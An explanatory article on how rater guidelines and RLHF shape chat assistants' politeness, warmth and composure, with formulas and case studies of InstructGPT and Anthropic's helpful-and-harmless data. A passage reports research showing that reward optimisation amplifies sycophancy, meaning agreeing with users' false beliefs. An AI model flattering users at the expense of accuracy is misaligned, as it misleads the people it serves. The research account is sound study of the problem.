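# Rater guidelines on politeness, warmth and composure in chat assistants

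## How instructions to raters reach an assistant's personality

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Models trained only to predict text converse poorly, so developers train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Many of those judgements come from raters, people whom the developer pays, often through a contracting firm, to write, compare or score answers. Raters work from rater guidelines, which are written instructions on what to reward and penalise.

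Assistants trained this way tend to be courteous, friendly and hard to provoke. A developer may have asked for that manner in writing, or raters may have chosen it so often, simply because they liked it, that the model acquired it. Either can produce the same behaviour, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how raters' choices shape a model's behaviour.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

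Instructions to raters usually reach an assistant's personality through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known description of the method is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which covers InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote demonstrations, example answers for the model to imitate, and OpenAI trained its existing model GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. For some 33,000 prompts, the raters then ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the demonstration-trained model. OpenAI split the rankings into pairs, 36 for a ranking of nine answers, and used them to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer to a prompt with one number, higher for answers that raters would probably choose.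 Finally, the demonstration-trained model answered another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it so that its answers scored higher.

Raters take part only in the first two stages, so the guidelines apply directly only there. In the third stage, the reward model replaces the raters, and any pattern it learned from their choices, intended or not, shapes many answers that no rater saw.

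A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, ties choices to scores. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}.$$

Equal rewards give a choice rate of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The rate depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. A choice rate of $p$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds. If raters choose the politer of two equally useful answers 60% of the time, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$.

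If training simply maximised the score, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they measure by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departure. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a large $\beta$ holds the model close to where it began, and a small one permits more aggressive pursuit of reward. This trade-off has an exact best solution, in which the new probability of an answer $y$ is

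$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

With only two kinds of answer, polite and blunt, the new odds of a polite answer equal the old odds times $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. Take $\beta = 0.2$ and a model that was polite half the time. The multiplier is $\exp(0.405/0.2)$, or about 7.6, so the odds go from 1:1 to 7.6:1 and the model is now polite about 88% of the time. A quicker route to the same number is to raise the raters' own odds, 1.5, to the power $1/\beta$, here 5. Changing one input at a time gives a feel for what drives the result:

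| Raters choose the politer answer | Model polite before | β | Model polite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.2 | 88% |
| 52% | 50% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.2 | 46% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.2 | 90% |

At $\beta = 1$, a model that starts out evenly split ends up reproducing the raters' split, and any smaller value exaggerates it. In the first row, raters chose the blunter answer four times in ten, and the trained model is blunt about once in nine answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the minority preference almost disappears, preference collapse. Repeating the last stage of training also exaggerates the split. If developers rerun it with the same reward, starting each time from the newly trained model, $k$ rounds amount to dividing $\beta$ by $k$, according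 to an asymptotic argument in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the general result behind the example, that optimisation increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with the exponential weight, $\exp(r/\beta)$, among the starting model's own answers. (Their coefficient is the reciprocal of $\beta$, so 0.2 here is 5 in their notation.) They were studying sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, but the theorem holds for any measurable feature of an answer, including courtesy. For each question in a set where the user voiced a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers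 scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the best-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 88% figure rests on several simplifying assumptions. One is that the two answers differ only in tone, whereas real raters weigh tone against accuracy and length, and a polite answer may win because it is longer. The others are that all polite answers get the same score, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues make the last two assumptions in their proofs and concede that deployed systems only approximate them. The value 0.2 is also only an illustration. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning passes on preferences less faithfully than the formula implies. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*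 (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models could come close to the way human raters weigh competing principles, but that reinforcement learning might not carry this over to the language model. The arithmetic shows how a mild preference can become a strong habit, but it does not predict how polite any given assistant will be.

### Politeness, warmth and composure

Politeness is courteous wording and the absence of rudeness. Warmth adds friendliness, empathy and interest in the user. Composure is staying even-tempered when provoked or distressed. Psychologists measure related qualities in people with the Big Five, which sorts personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and researchers have given Big Five questionnaires to chat assistants. Politeness, warmth and composure do not all fit the Big Five equally well.

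Of the three qualities, politeness most closely matches an established personality trait. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) describes agreeableness as a broad tendency toward altruism and cooperation with two aspects: politeness, which covers respecting others, keeping to social norms and holding back aggressive impulses, and compassion, which is emotional concern for others. In games with 560 people, politeness was associated with prosocial choices across all the games, while compassion was not. This suggests that the two are distinct in people even though they correlate, so a guideline that asks for courtesy does not by itself ask for warmth.

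Warmth is harder to assign to a single trait. It overlaps with compassion, but Schwaba, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2020) point out in *A facet atlas* that interpersonal warmth blends extraversion and agreeableness, and that some questionnaires place it under the first and others under the second. The theory behind the widely used NEO questionnaires lists it as a subscale of extraversion, as *A Longitudinal Multilevel Study of the "Social" Genotype* notes. An assistant that becomes warmer in training may therefore change on both scales, and a study that reports only agreeableness would miss part of the change.

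Composure corresponds to low neuroticism, which psychologists also call emotional stability. Neuroticism has two aspects, which *Withdrawn and wired* illustrates with questionnaire items: volatility ("Get angry easily") and withdrawal ("Worry about things"). An assistant that answers an insult calmly shows low volatility, and one that voices no anxiety or self-doubt shows low withdrawal. Composure overlaps with politeness, since the Big Five counts holding back aggressive impulses as politeness. HEXACO, a rival six-factor model, also puts patience and tolerance under agreeableness. A single instruction not to retort could therefore shift both agreeableness and neuroticism scores. The questionnaires also include items about feelings, but researchers can measure only the wording of a language model's answers.

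### Where a trait can enter

Guidelines shape an assistant's personality most directly when they tell raters to value a trait, as when OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to value kindness. Such an instruction affects both kinds of data, because raters keep it in mind when they write demonstrations and when they choose between answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes data buyers and vendors agreeing on instructions that can be long and intricate, full of corner cases and priorities, then using the first weeks of a contract to calibrate. Instructions can also have too strong an effect. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have led raters to favour answers that hedged and the reward model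 to learn the pattern.

A prompt can make an assistant polite before any rater sees an answer. Developers often prompt the starting model, which writes the first answers for raters to compare, with a description of a helpful, courteous assistant. Training multiplies the odds the model already has, so if the prompt makes it polite 90% of the time and raters are indifferent to tone, it can still be polite 90% of the time after training, as in the last row of the table. If every answer is polite, the comparisons can't show whether raters care about politeness.

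Demonstrations can shape an assistant's personality without any comparisons between answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 exchanges between users and chatbots, rewrote the chatbot's side in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They measured warmth by how much more probable a text is after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Most of the gain in warmth came within two passes through the data. The warmer models' error rates were also about 7 percentage points higher on average. When the same warmth instructions went into a prompt instead, for two of the models, reliability fell by a smaller and less consistent amount. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can instil warmth without a reward model, though it used rewritten answers rather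 than demonstrations by paid raters.

The choice of raters also matters. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by a screening test on sensitive content and partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Selecting raters this way can introduce preferences that aren't in the written instructions. The effect on overall preference looks small, since a separate group of raters, hired without the screening, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But that result concerns whole answers, so it doesn't show whether selection affected tone. On personality traits, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that experts and non-experts encourage similar traits, experts less strongly, and that AI raters encourage them more strongly than either group. Differences in strength have a large effect under the formula,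 where a 52% preference leads to 60% politeness and a 60% preference leads to 88%.

Finally, raters follow their own taste where the guidelines give no instruction or make conflicting demands. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges. In two public datasets of safety comparisons, they found that raters had a great deal of it and often used it arbitrarily. Lambert thinks sycophancy reflects human biases outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour the more supportive or face-saving answer without sharing the user's opinion, or may simply agree with that opinion. They conjecture that the effect of agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

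### Telling a specified trait from an emergent one

A specified trait is one that the developer asked for in writing, whether in the guidelines, a prompt, a rule or an example. An emergent trait came from raters' choices without being requested in any instruction. Screening raters for agreement with researchers is deliberate, but a taste that results from it counts as emergent because nobody requested it. The two categories do not cover every trait, since some may not come from raters at all. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, reports experiments in which models trained on stories picked up the preferences of helpful characters, although the stories showed those preferences only through gesture and action.

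The cleanest test would be to split the raters into two groups, give both the same pairs of equally useful answers, and include the sentence about courtesy in only one group's guidelines. If both groups choose the politer answer 60% of the time, the preference is the raters' own. If the group with the sentence does so but the other group splits evenly, the preference comes from the instruction. If the figures are 55% without the sentence and 60% with it, both contribute. In that case, for a model that starts out polite half the time, with $\beta = 0.2$, the formula predicts that the raters' own taste would make it polite 73% of the time and the instruction would add another 15 points. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more study was needed of how different instruction sets affect raters' data and the resulting model.

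Other evidence is easier to get. Researchers can find the stage at which a trait appeared by measuring it in the pretrained model, then with the developer's prompt added, then after training on demonstrations, and finally after reinforcement learning. Any warmth the model shows before raters first compare its answers did not come from those comparisons. Researchers can also test whether a reward model favours a trait by having it score matched answers that differ only in tone, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement, but this does not show why the raters favoured it. Studies of what raters choose without instructions on tone are the closest substitute for the split experiment on that question.

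Outsiders mostly have to rely on incomplete documents. Companies often publish only excerpts of their guidelines, and the guidelines change during a project. OpenAI also answered its raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so some of the instructions they followed were never in the guidelines. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A published line calling for friendliness proves that the developer specified it, but not how much the line affected the assistant's personality. If an excerpt has no such line, that is only weak evidence that the assistant's warmth came from raters' taste. The evidence is stronger if uninstructed raters show the same preference or the developer has published the guidelines in full.

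## InstructGPT, early 2022: kindness and the customer-assistant test

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and made it the default on its API, the paid service through which other companies build on its models. Ouyang and colleagues published two sets of rater guidelines with it, an excerpt on judging answers to customers' prompts and the complete instructions for a smaller task on toxic text. Neither contains the words "warm" or "friendly", and "polite" appears only once, in a sample user request for help with an email.

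### Helpful, truthful and harmless

For each prompt, raters judged whether the answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task, and gave six examples of how to do this: using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, allowing for users in other countries ("football" need not mean the American game), asking for clarification when the prompt is too confusing, not rambling, and not inventing context. These all concern content or brevity, so they give raters no reason to prefer a friendly answer to a brusque one. Since friendliness takes extra words, raters may slightly prefer the brusque one.

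A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise, and raters should not accept a reply that the matter isn't totally clear. Here OpenAI preferred contradicting the user to a vaguer reply that might have spared them embarrassment.

OpenAI defined harm to include psychological and social harm to people as well as damage to property, institutions and the environment. Its first example of harmless behaviour was treating other humans with "kindness, respect and consideration", which included not denigrating groups or using biased language about them. The other examples were avoiding abusive, threatening or offensive language, not writing sexual or violent content that nobody requested, and not giving bad advice or promoting illegal activity.

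The kindness line is ambiguous. "Other humans" could include the user, which would make considerate replies a requirement. But the rest of the line is about slurs on groups, so a rater could also read it as covering only the people an answer mentions, and a curt reply to the user would then break no rule. On either reading, OpenAI listed kindness with the harms to avoid, so raters had a reason to mark down an unkind answer but no instruction to rate the kinder of two decent answers higher.

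When the criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outrank helpfulness. The rater ranks the more helpful answer higher only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice or therapy. If two answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the rater ranks the one more likely to harm the end user lower, or calls a tie if the task doesn't make that clear.

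### The customer-assistant test

For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Beyond that, it left them to use their best judgement.

The customer-assistant test matters more for personality than its place near the end of the guidelines suggests, because it decides borderline cases, where two answers are equally good in substance and tone has the most influence. OpenAI asked raters to settle these cases by imagining a customer assistant, without naming a trait to look for. Most people expect customer service staff to be courteous and keep their temper, so the role implies some politeness. The amount of warmth depends on the rater, since some people enjoy a chatty assistant and others want only the answer. The test therefore specifies courtesy loosely, and any warmth that entered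 through it is emergent.

The rating form also mentioned the customer assistant role. Raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes/no questions, including "Inappropriate for customer assistant". They then ranked all the answers to the prompt, having already thought about customer service.

OpenAI used the customer-assistant question as a proxy for harm. Earlier in the project, raters had judged whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this took too much speculation about how customers would use it, so OpenAI switched to narrower questions. Raters answering the customer-assistant question therefore probably flagged obscene or hostile text more often than curt text. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. Politeness may not be the reason, because GPT-3 often failed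 to do the task at all. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story prompts, which would be useless from a customer assistant regardless of tone.

Another yes/no question was "Expresses moral judgment". The form attached no penalty to a yes, but most of the neighbouring questions describe defects, so raters may well have treated this as one too. If so, they would have favoured answers that don't lecture the user, which is the closest the form comes to a criterion for tolerance. The effect is hard to check because raters ticked most of the boxes too rarely to show significant differences between models. The reward model also learned only from the rankings, so a tick could affect training only if it changed the answer's ranking.

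Other developers reused only parts of the guidelines. Lambert (2023) based part of *Comparison Labeling Instructions* on them and asked raters which of two chatbot answers they personally found more useful. His text includes neither the kindness line nor the customer assistant, so raters had only their own taste to judge tone by.

### Ranking three answers

Suppose a user's train leaves at 14:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, and the user asks when it arrives. Answer A is "17:15." Answer B is "You'll arrive at 17:15. Have a lovely trip!" Answer C is "You'll arrive at 16:15. Have a lovely trip!"

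C ranks last because it gives a wrong arrival time. The exception for much more helpful answers doesn't apply, since a wrong time isn't helpful. C would also lose if helpfulness were the top priority.

A and B are both true and harmless, and both solve the task. The example about rambling slightly favours A, which is a few words shorter. The kindness line favours B, if the rater thinks it covers the user. The rule about harm to the end user doesn't apply. That leaves the customer-assistant test. Many raters would probably pick B, though one who dislikes chirpy service would pick A. A rater who sees no real difference can rank them as tied. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and dropped them before training the reward model.

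When a rater ranks B (accurate and warm) over A (accurate but curt) over C (warm but inaccurate), the reward model gets three pairs. B and C are both warm, so that pair teaches the model only about accuracy. In A over C, a curt answer beats a warm one, which taken alone counts slightly against warmth. Only B over A rewards warmth, and that preference depends on the rater's idea of good service. If the rater ties A and B, the only remaining pair that differs in tone favours the curt answer. Over thousands of prompts, the effect of accuracy should cancel out if wrong answers are curt as often as they are warm, so the reward for warmth would reflect the raters' preferences in customer service.

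### Rudeness as toxicity

OpenAI's second set of guidelines covers RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of sentence openings, some offensive, for a model to continue. OpenAI defined toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text", so rudeness itself counted as a fault in this task. Raters scored how toxic each continuation was, how toxic it was relative to its opening and how plausibly it followed, and then ranked the continuations. When all were plausible, raters had to rank a less toxic one above a slightly more plausible one. This is the only place in the printed guidelines where courtesy explicitly takes priority over another quality.

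The task measured finished models and did not supply training data. Ouyang and colleagues also scored the models with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, under three conditions. The figures below are for the largest models, and lower scores mean less toxic text.

| Model | No instruction | Instructed to be polite and respectful | Instructed to be biased and offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
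| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Trained on demonstrations only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It scored 16% lower than GPT-3 on toxicity when asked to be polite, and 40% higher when asked for offensive language. Human raters also judged InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt called for respect, and about the same when it didn't. This evidence suggests that training made InstructGPT better at following instructions about manners but not more courteous by default.

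The test is weak evidence of how a model would answer a user's question, because a model that faithfully continues a nasty sentence will write something nasty. The demonstration-trained model scored lowest with no instruction, but its continuations were also the least plausible, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it produced very short or degenerate text. Even so, if training on comparisons had instilled a strong general habit of courtesy, some sign of it should have appeared in the first column.

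### Which rules applied during training

The customer-assistant excerpt comes from the instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations. When raters labelled the training data, they ranked helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for evaluation because it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. It had not used that order in training because doing so would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and how much a model should refuse depends on the application.

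The paper links to a full version of the instructions, but its online repository, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), lists that document as instructions for the final evaluations, next to the toxicity instructions, and lists none for training. OpenAI also revised the guidelines during the project, changing the fields on the form and amending confusing or inconsistent passages. The published toxicity guidelines still contain an inconsistency, since they define plausibility on a scale from 1 to 7 and then give 2 as the score of a plausible answer. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), researchers also gave raters direct feedback on specific examples and talked to them informally.

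The excerpt omits at least one instruction that affected InstructGPT's manner, which was to reward epistemic humility. The Clinton example even steers raters in the opposite direction by penalising false uncertainty. The excerpt could also be missing an instruction about friendliness.

If the kindness line was already in the training version, it belonged to a criterion that ranked below helpfulness, so it could have decided the order only between answers that were about equally helpful. If a user asked for an insulting limerick, a rater should then have preferred a good one to a gentle limerick that ignored the request. This fits the third column of the table.

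Small preferences between such answers could still have had a large effect, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. OpenAI set its coefficient, β, at 0.02, a tenth of the value in the illustration above. The formula then predicts that if raters choose the politer answer just 52% of the time, a model that starts out polite in half its answers ends up polite in 98% of them. Real training falls short of that optimum, and the toxicity scores did not change by that much. But with β this low, a mild preference shared by the raters could have affected the model more than anything OpenAI wrote about kindness.

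### Choosing the raters

OpenAI selected its training raters on four criteria:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and answers, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers. Sensitive meant anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, political and judgemental text.
2. They ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and OpenAI again measured agreement with its researchers.
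3. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed nuance, and researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI used this question because the law prevented it from hiring by demographic group.

The final choice was subjective, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

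The first criterion tests whether candidates notice offence, which is different from being courteous. The second is more likely to have passed on a particular tone. Candidates ranked answers by overall quality, which includes tone, so those who shared the researchers' taste in tone were more likely to be hired. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A cutoff of 75% therefore favoured people who ranked answers much as OpenAI's own staff would.

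The third criterion comes closest to specifying a manner. The researchers selected people whose way of handling a delicate subject they liked, and some of what those people later wrote became demonstrations for the model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues didn't publish what a response needed to score a 6, but tact was presumably part of it. Selection therefore gave OpenAI a second way to choose a manner, at least on sensitive subjects, although the resulting taste still counts as emergent.

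It is doubtful that the screening made much difference. Screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while an unscreened group that OpenAI hired for comparison agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had produced a distinctive shared taste, the screened group should have agreed more. OpenAI also split its training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, so only a small part of what they learned was specific to those raters.

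Neither result reveals much about tastes that all the raters shared, because a shared taste doesn't lower agreement or create a gap between groups. Both groups of raters came through the same two firms, Upwork and Scale AI, and may have had similar ideas about a good customer assistant. Individual taste also affected the data directly, since most comparisons had only one rater, to limit costs.

Only 19 of the roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Among them, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Ideas of good manners differ between countries, so this mix could well have affected which answers seemed courteous. OpenAI did not compare choices by nationality, and a comparison of so few people would have shown little. All 19 agreed that the instructions were clear about what to do. Nothing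 in their answers suggests that they felt torn between the guidelines and their own judgement, though raters who answer a voluntary survey may be more contented than the rest.

### Verdicts on politeness, warmth and composure

OpenAI mainly set a minimum standard of politeness. The kindness line and the ban on abusive language penalise rudeness, and the customer-assistant test goes somewhat further by favouring the manners of a service job. These instructions are documented only for the evaluations. Raters probably had similar ones in training, because OpenAI revised a single set of instructions over time, but politeness would have ranked below doing what the user asked at that stage.

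Nothing OpenAI published asked raters for warmth, whereas Anthropic explicitly asked its raters for friendliness the same year. The training data also left little room for warmth. The median demonstration was 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts that raters wrote themselves and 39 for customers' prompts. Only 8.4% of the prompts used for comparisons were chat. Customers could request a manner in their prompts. For example, one sample prompt in the paper's appendix describes a "very friendly" assistant, and another describes a chatbot called Marv that gives reluctant, sarcastic answers. A rater following the user's intention should have rewarded warmth in the first case and sarcasm in the second. Any warmth that InstructGPT showed without such a prompt probably came from raters' idea of a pleasant customer assistant, which would make it emergent. But OpenAI did not measure warmth,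 so it is unclear whether InstructGPT showed much.

The printed guidelines do not specify composure either, except that their ban on abusive language rules out answering an insult with another. They do not cover how to reply to an angry or distressed user, which OpenAI addressed only in later documents. The screening may have favoured calm writers, but they had few chances to teach the model composure, since raters marked only 0.9% of the demonstration prompts and 6.9% of the comparison prompts as containing sensitive content. There is no good evidence that composure emerged from raters' choices. If InstructGPT was even-tempered, GPT-3 or the scarcity of provocation in the training data may be as much the reason.

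## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022: raters' judgement and a request for friendliness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which later released Claude, trained an assistant on two separate sets of preference comparisons. In the helpfulness task, raters asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful answer.

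Bai and colleagues write in their introduction that their goal is "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean, and that for the most part they let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. They hoped the variety of many people's intuitions would make up for lighter checking. But an appendix reproduces part of a page of advanced instructions in which Anthropic told raters that the AI should always be "polite and friendly".

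The two statements are compatible if the first covers only the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" and the second is a separate rule about manners. But a reader of the introduction alone would attribute any friendliness in the trained model to the raters' own taste rather than to the instructions. In their account of data collection, Bai and colleagues mention one exception to the hands-off approach, which is that they explicitly told raters that lying isn't helpful. They don't mention manners there.

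### What the advanced instructions asked for

Anthropic told raters to judge whether an answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt either to help them directly or to draw out information that would make it easier to help later. It added that the right manner depends on the request. Helping a rater with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy and understanding, but the assistant should answer a practical request concisely and not prolong the conversation with irrelevant questions.

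The assistant was supposed to help as a friend or an expert on the subject would. A friend is a warmer comparison than OpenAI's customer assistant, but an expert may not be, so raters had some choice about how much warmth to expect.

The line about politeness and friendliness came last in the general guidance, after warnings about invented facts, false claims to have looked something up, and chatter. Anthropic followed it with a rule that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. It then gave raters two worked examples of how to judge replies.

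| Question | Reply | Anthropic's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta | Gives an exact price of $317 for 8 October | Terrible, because the assistant can't know this |
| | Explains that it has no current data, estimates a few hundred dollars and suggests a search engine | Good advice, suitably humble |
| | Says that it can't search the internet, so it can't help | Good, but not quite as helpful as the reply above |
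| How to introduce a new dog to a cat | Calls the pets really cute and asks for a fuller description | Friendly but indirect |
| | Recommends a pet website and gives a link | Suspicious, because the assistant often invents websites |
| | Cites a 70% statistic and recommends feeding the animals side by side | Wrong, overconfident and based on made-up figures |
| | Describes its own cats and dogs and passes on advice from its son Cody | Misleading and dishonest |
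| | Recommends a slow, controlled introduction, a safe space for each animal and professional help for serious problems | Good advice, suitably humble |

Anthropic marked down the two most personable replies. It called the reply about cute pets friendly but objected that the assistant didn't need a description to start helping. It objected to the reply about Cody because an AI has no pets or son. In the same comment, it told raters that the assistant may show empathy and understanding but should not claim to have an independent life.

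None of the examples shows a rude reply or credits a reply for being friendly. The reply that the assistant can't search the internet and so can't help is curt but civil, and Anthropic called it good, faulting only its usefulness. The best reply about the dog and cat contains no greeting or compliment. A rater who learned mainly from the examples would therefore have valued directness and accuracy well above charm.

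In the earlier train example, the request for friendliness favours "You'll arrive at 17:15. Have a lovely trip!", while the warning about chatter and the advice to answer practical requests concisely favour giving only the time. Four friendly words are probably not what Anthropic meant by chatter, so most raters who had read the page would have had a slight reason to choose the friendlier answer.

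### Who read them, and who followed them

Raters saw basic instructions in a pop-up window when they opened the task. For the helpfulness task, the window also linked to the advanced page, but Bai and colleagues don't report how many raters followed the link. The basic instructions that Anthropic had published with an earlier paper don't mention politeness. They invite raters to treat the AI like a friend or an expert, and one suggested task, comforting a parent whose daughter has left for college, gave raters a chance to judge warmth.

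Raters also broke rules that Anthropic had stated more emphatically than the one about friendliness. The advanced page warned them to view any web link with great suspicion and never to reward falsehoods, and the basic instructions gave a similar warning. But Bai and colleagues found that raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Raters may have followed the friendliness rule more faithfully, since noticing a friendly tone takes less effort than checking a link. Still, their preference for answers with dead links is good evidence that they did not reliably follow Anthropic's instructions.

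Anthropic's staff also guided raters on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they talked every day with a group of regular raters and discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project they posted a list of suggestions there. For example, raters could ask the model whether it had a family and encourage it to admit that it was an AI, or ask it to turn an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one. Staff also wanted the model to contradict nonsense, for example by telling a user not to cook pasta with machine screws. None of the suggestions is about how warm the assistant itself should sound, though the question about a family repeats the lesson of the Cody example.

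The rating form probably reduced the influence of tone. Raters could express a strong or weak preference, and Anthropic told them to pick a button near the middle when two answers were equally helpful or unhelpful. It then discarded every comparison with the weakest preference. If two answers differed only in manner, a rater following the instructions would probably have chosen a middle button, and the pair would not have reached the reward model. OpenAI's customer-assistant test, which settled close cases, increased the influence of tone.

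### A polite model before the first comparison

A prompt had already shaped the manner of the model whose answers raters first compared. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, steered a plain language model with a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 fictional conversations between people and an assistant. Two Anthropic researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, and the paper describes the assistant in it as always polite, helpful and accurate.

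The prompt itself goes further than that description. It introduces an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", and emotional awareness is a large part of warmth. Askell and colleagues link to the full text, a GitHub file by jareddk titled *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*.

Several of the conversations show these traits. In the longest emotional one, a user feels uneasy about a friend's parenting, and the assistant first asks whether the user wants help processing feelings or solutions. It then reflects the user's feelings back much as a counsellor would. In another, a worried job applicant asks for reassurance, and the assistant is warm without being sycophantic, kindly declining to raise false hopes.

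The adjectives do not include composure, but one conversation in the prompt shows it. A user demands to know whether women should stay at home, dismisses the assistant's careful replies and complains that the exchange is really frustrating. The assistant apologises, says it is doing its best, and gives a factual statement of the United Nations' position on women's rights. A written example counts as a request, so Anthropic did ask for composure, but only under mild provocation. The user is impatient, and nobody in the prompt insults the assistant.

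A prompt this long takes up much of the text that a model can consider at once, so Askell and colleagues trained its effect into the model by a method they call context distillation. They took ordinary text from a large collection and had the original model predict it with the prompt placed in front. They then trained a copy, which did not see the prompt, to make the same predictions. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ the ordinary text, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the copy, training minimises

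$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they match.

Askell and colleagues use a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 to illustrate how distilling the prompt differs from training the model on it directly. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on the list learns to count but does not learn to predict 64 at the start of a new text. Likewise, training on the 14 conversations would have taught the model to produce similar text, whereas distillation taught it to behave as though the conversations were in its prompt.

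The distilled model kept most of the prompt's effect. In chat, raters preferred the prompted model to it only about 53% of the time. Both produced less toxic text than the plain model in an automatic test, and at larger sizes they scored about the same.

At the start of the project, raters saw answers only from the distilled model, which was also the starting point for every later RLHF model. Bai and colleagues didn't train on raters' demonstrations, so the prompt took the place of example answers like those OpenAI's contractors wrote.

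The prompt limited what raters' choices could show. If one in ten of the distilled model's answers were blunt, two answers to the same message would differ in courtesy only $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time, or in about 7,900 of the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the first batch. The other 36,000 or so would give no evidence of whether raters cared about courtesy.

The prompt also made politeness hard to train away. If the starting model is polite 95% of the time, the formula from the first section, with its illustrative $\beta$ of 0.2, implies that raters would have to choose the blunter answer about 64% of the time to bring politeness down to 50%. Nobody measured how polite the distilled model was, so the 95% and 64% figures are only illustrations.

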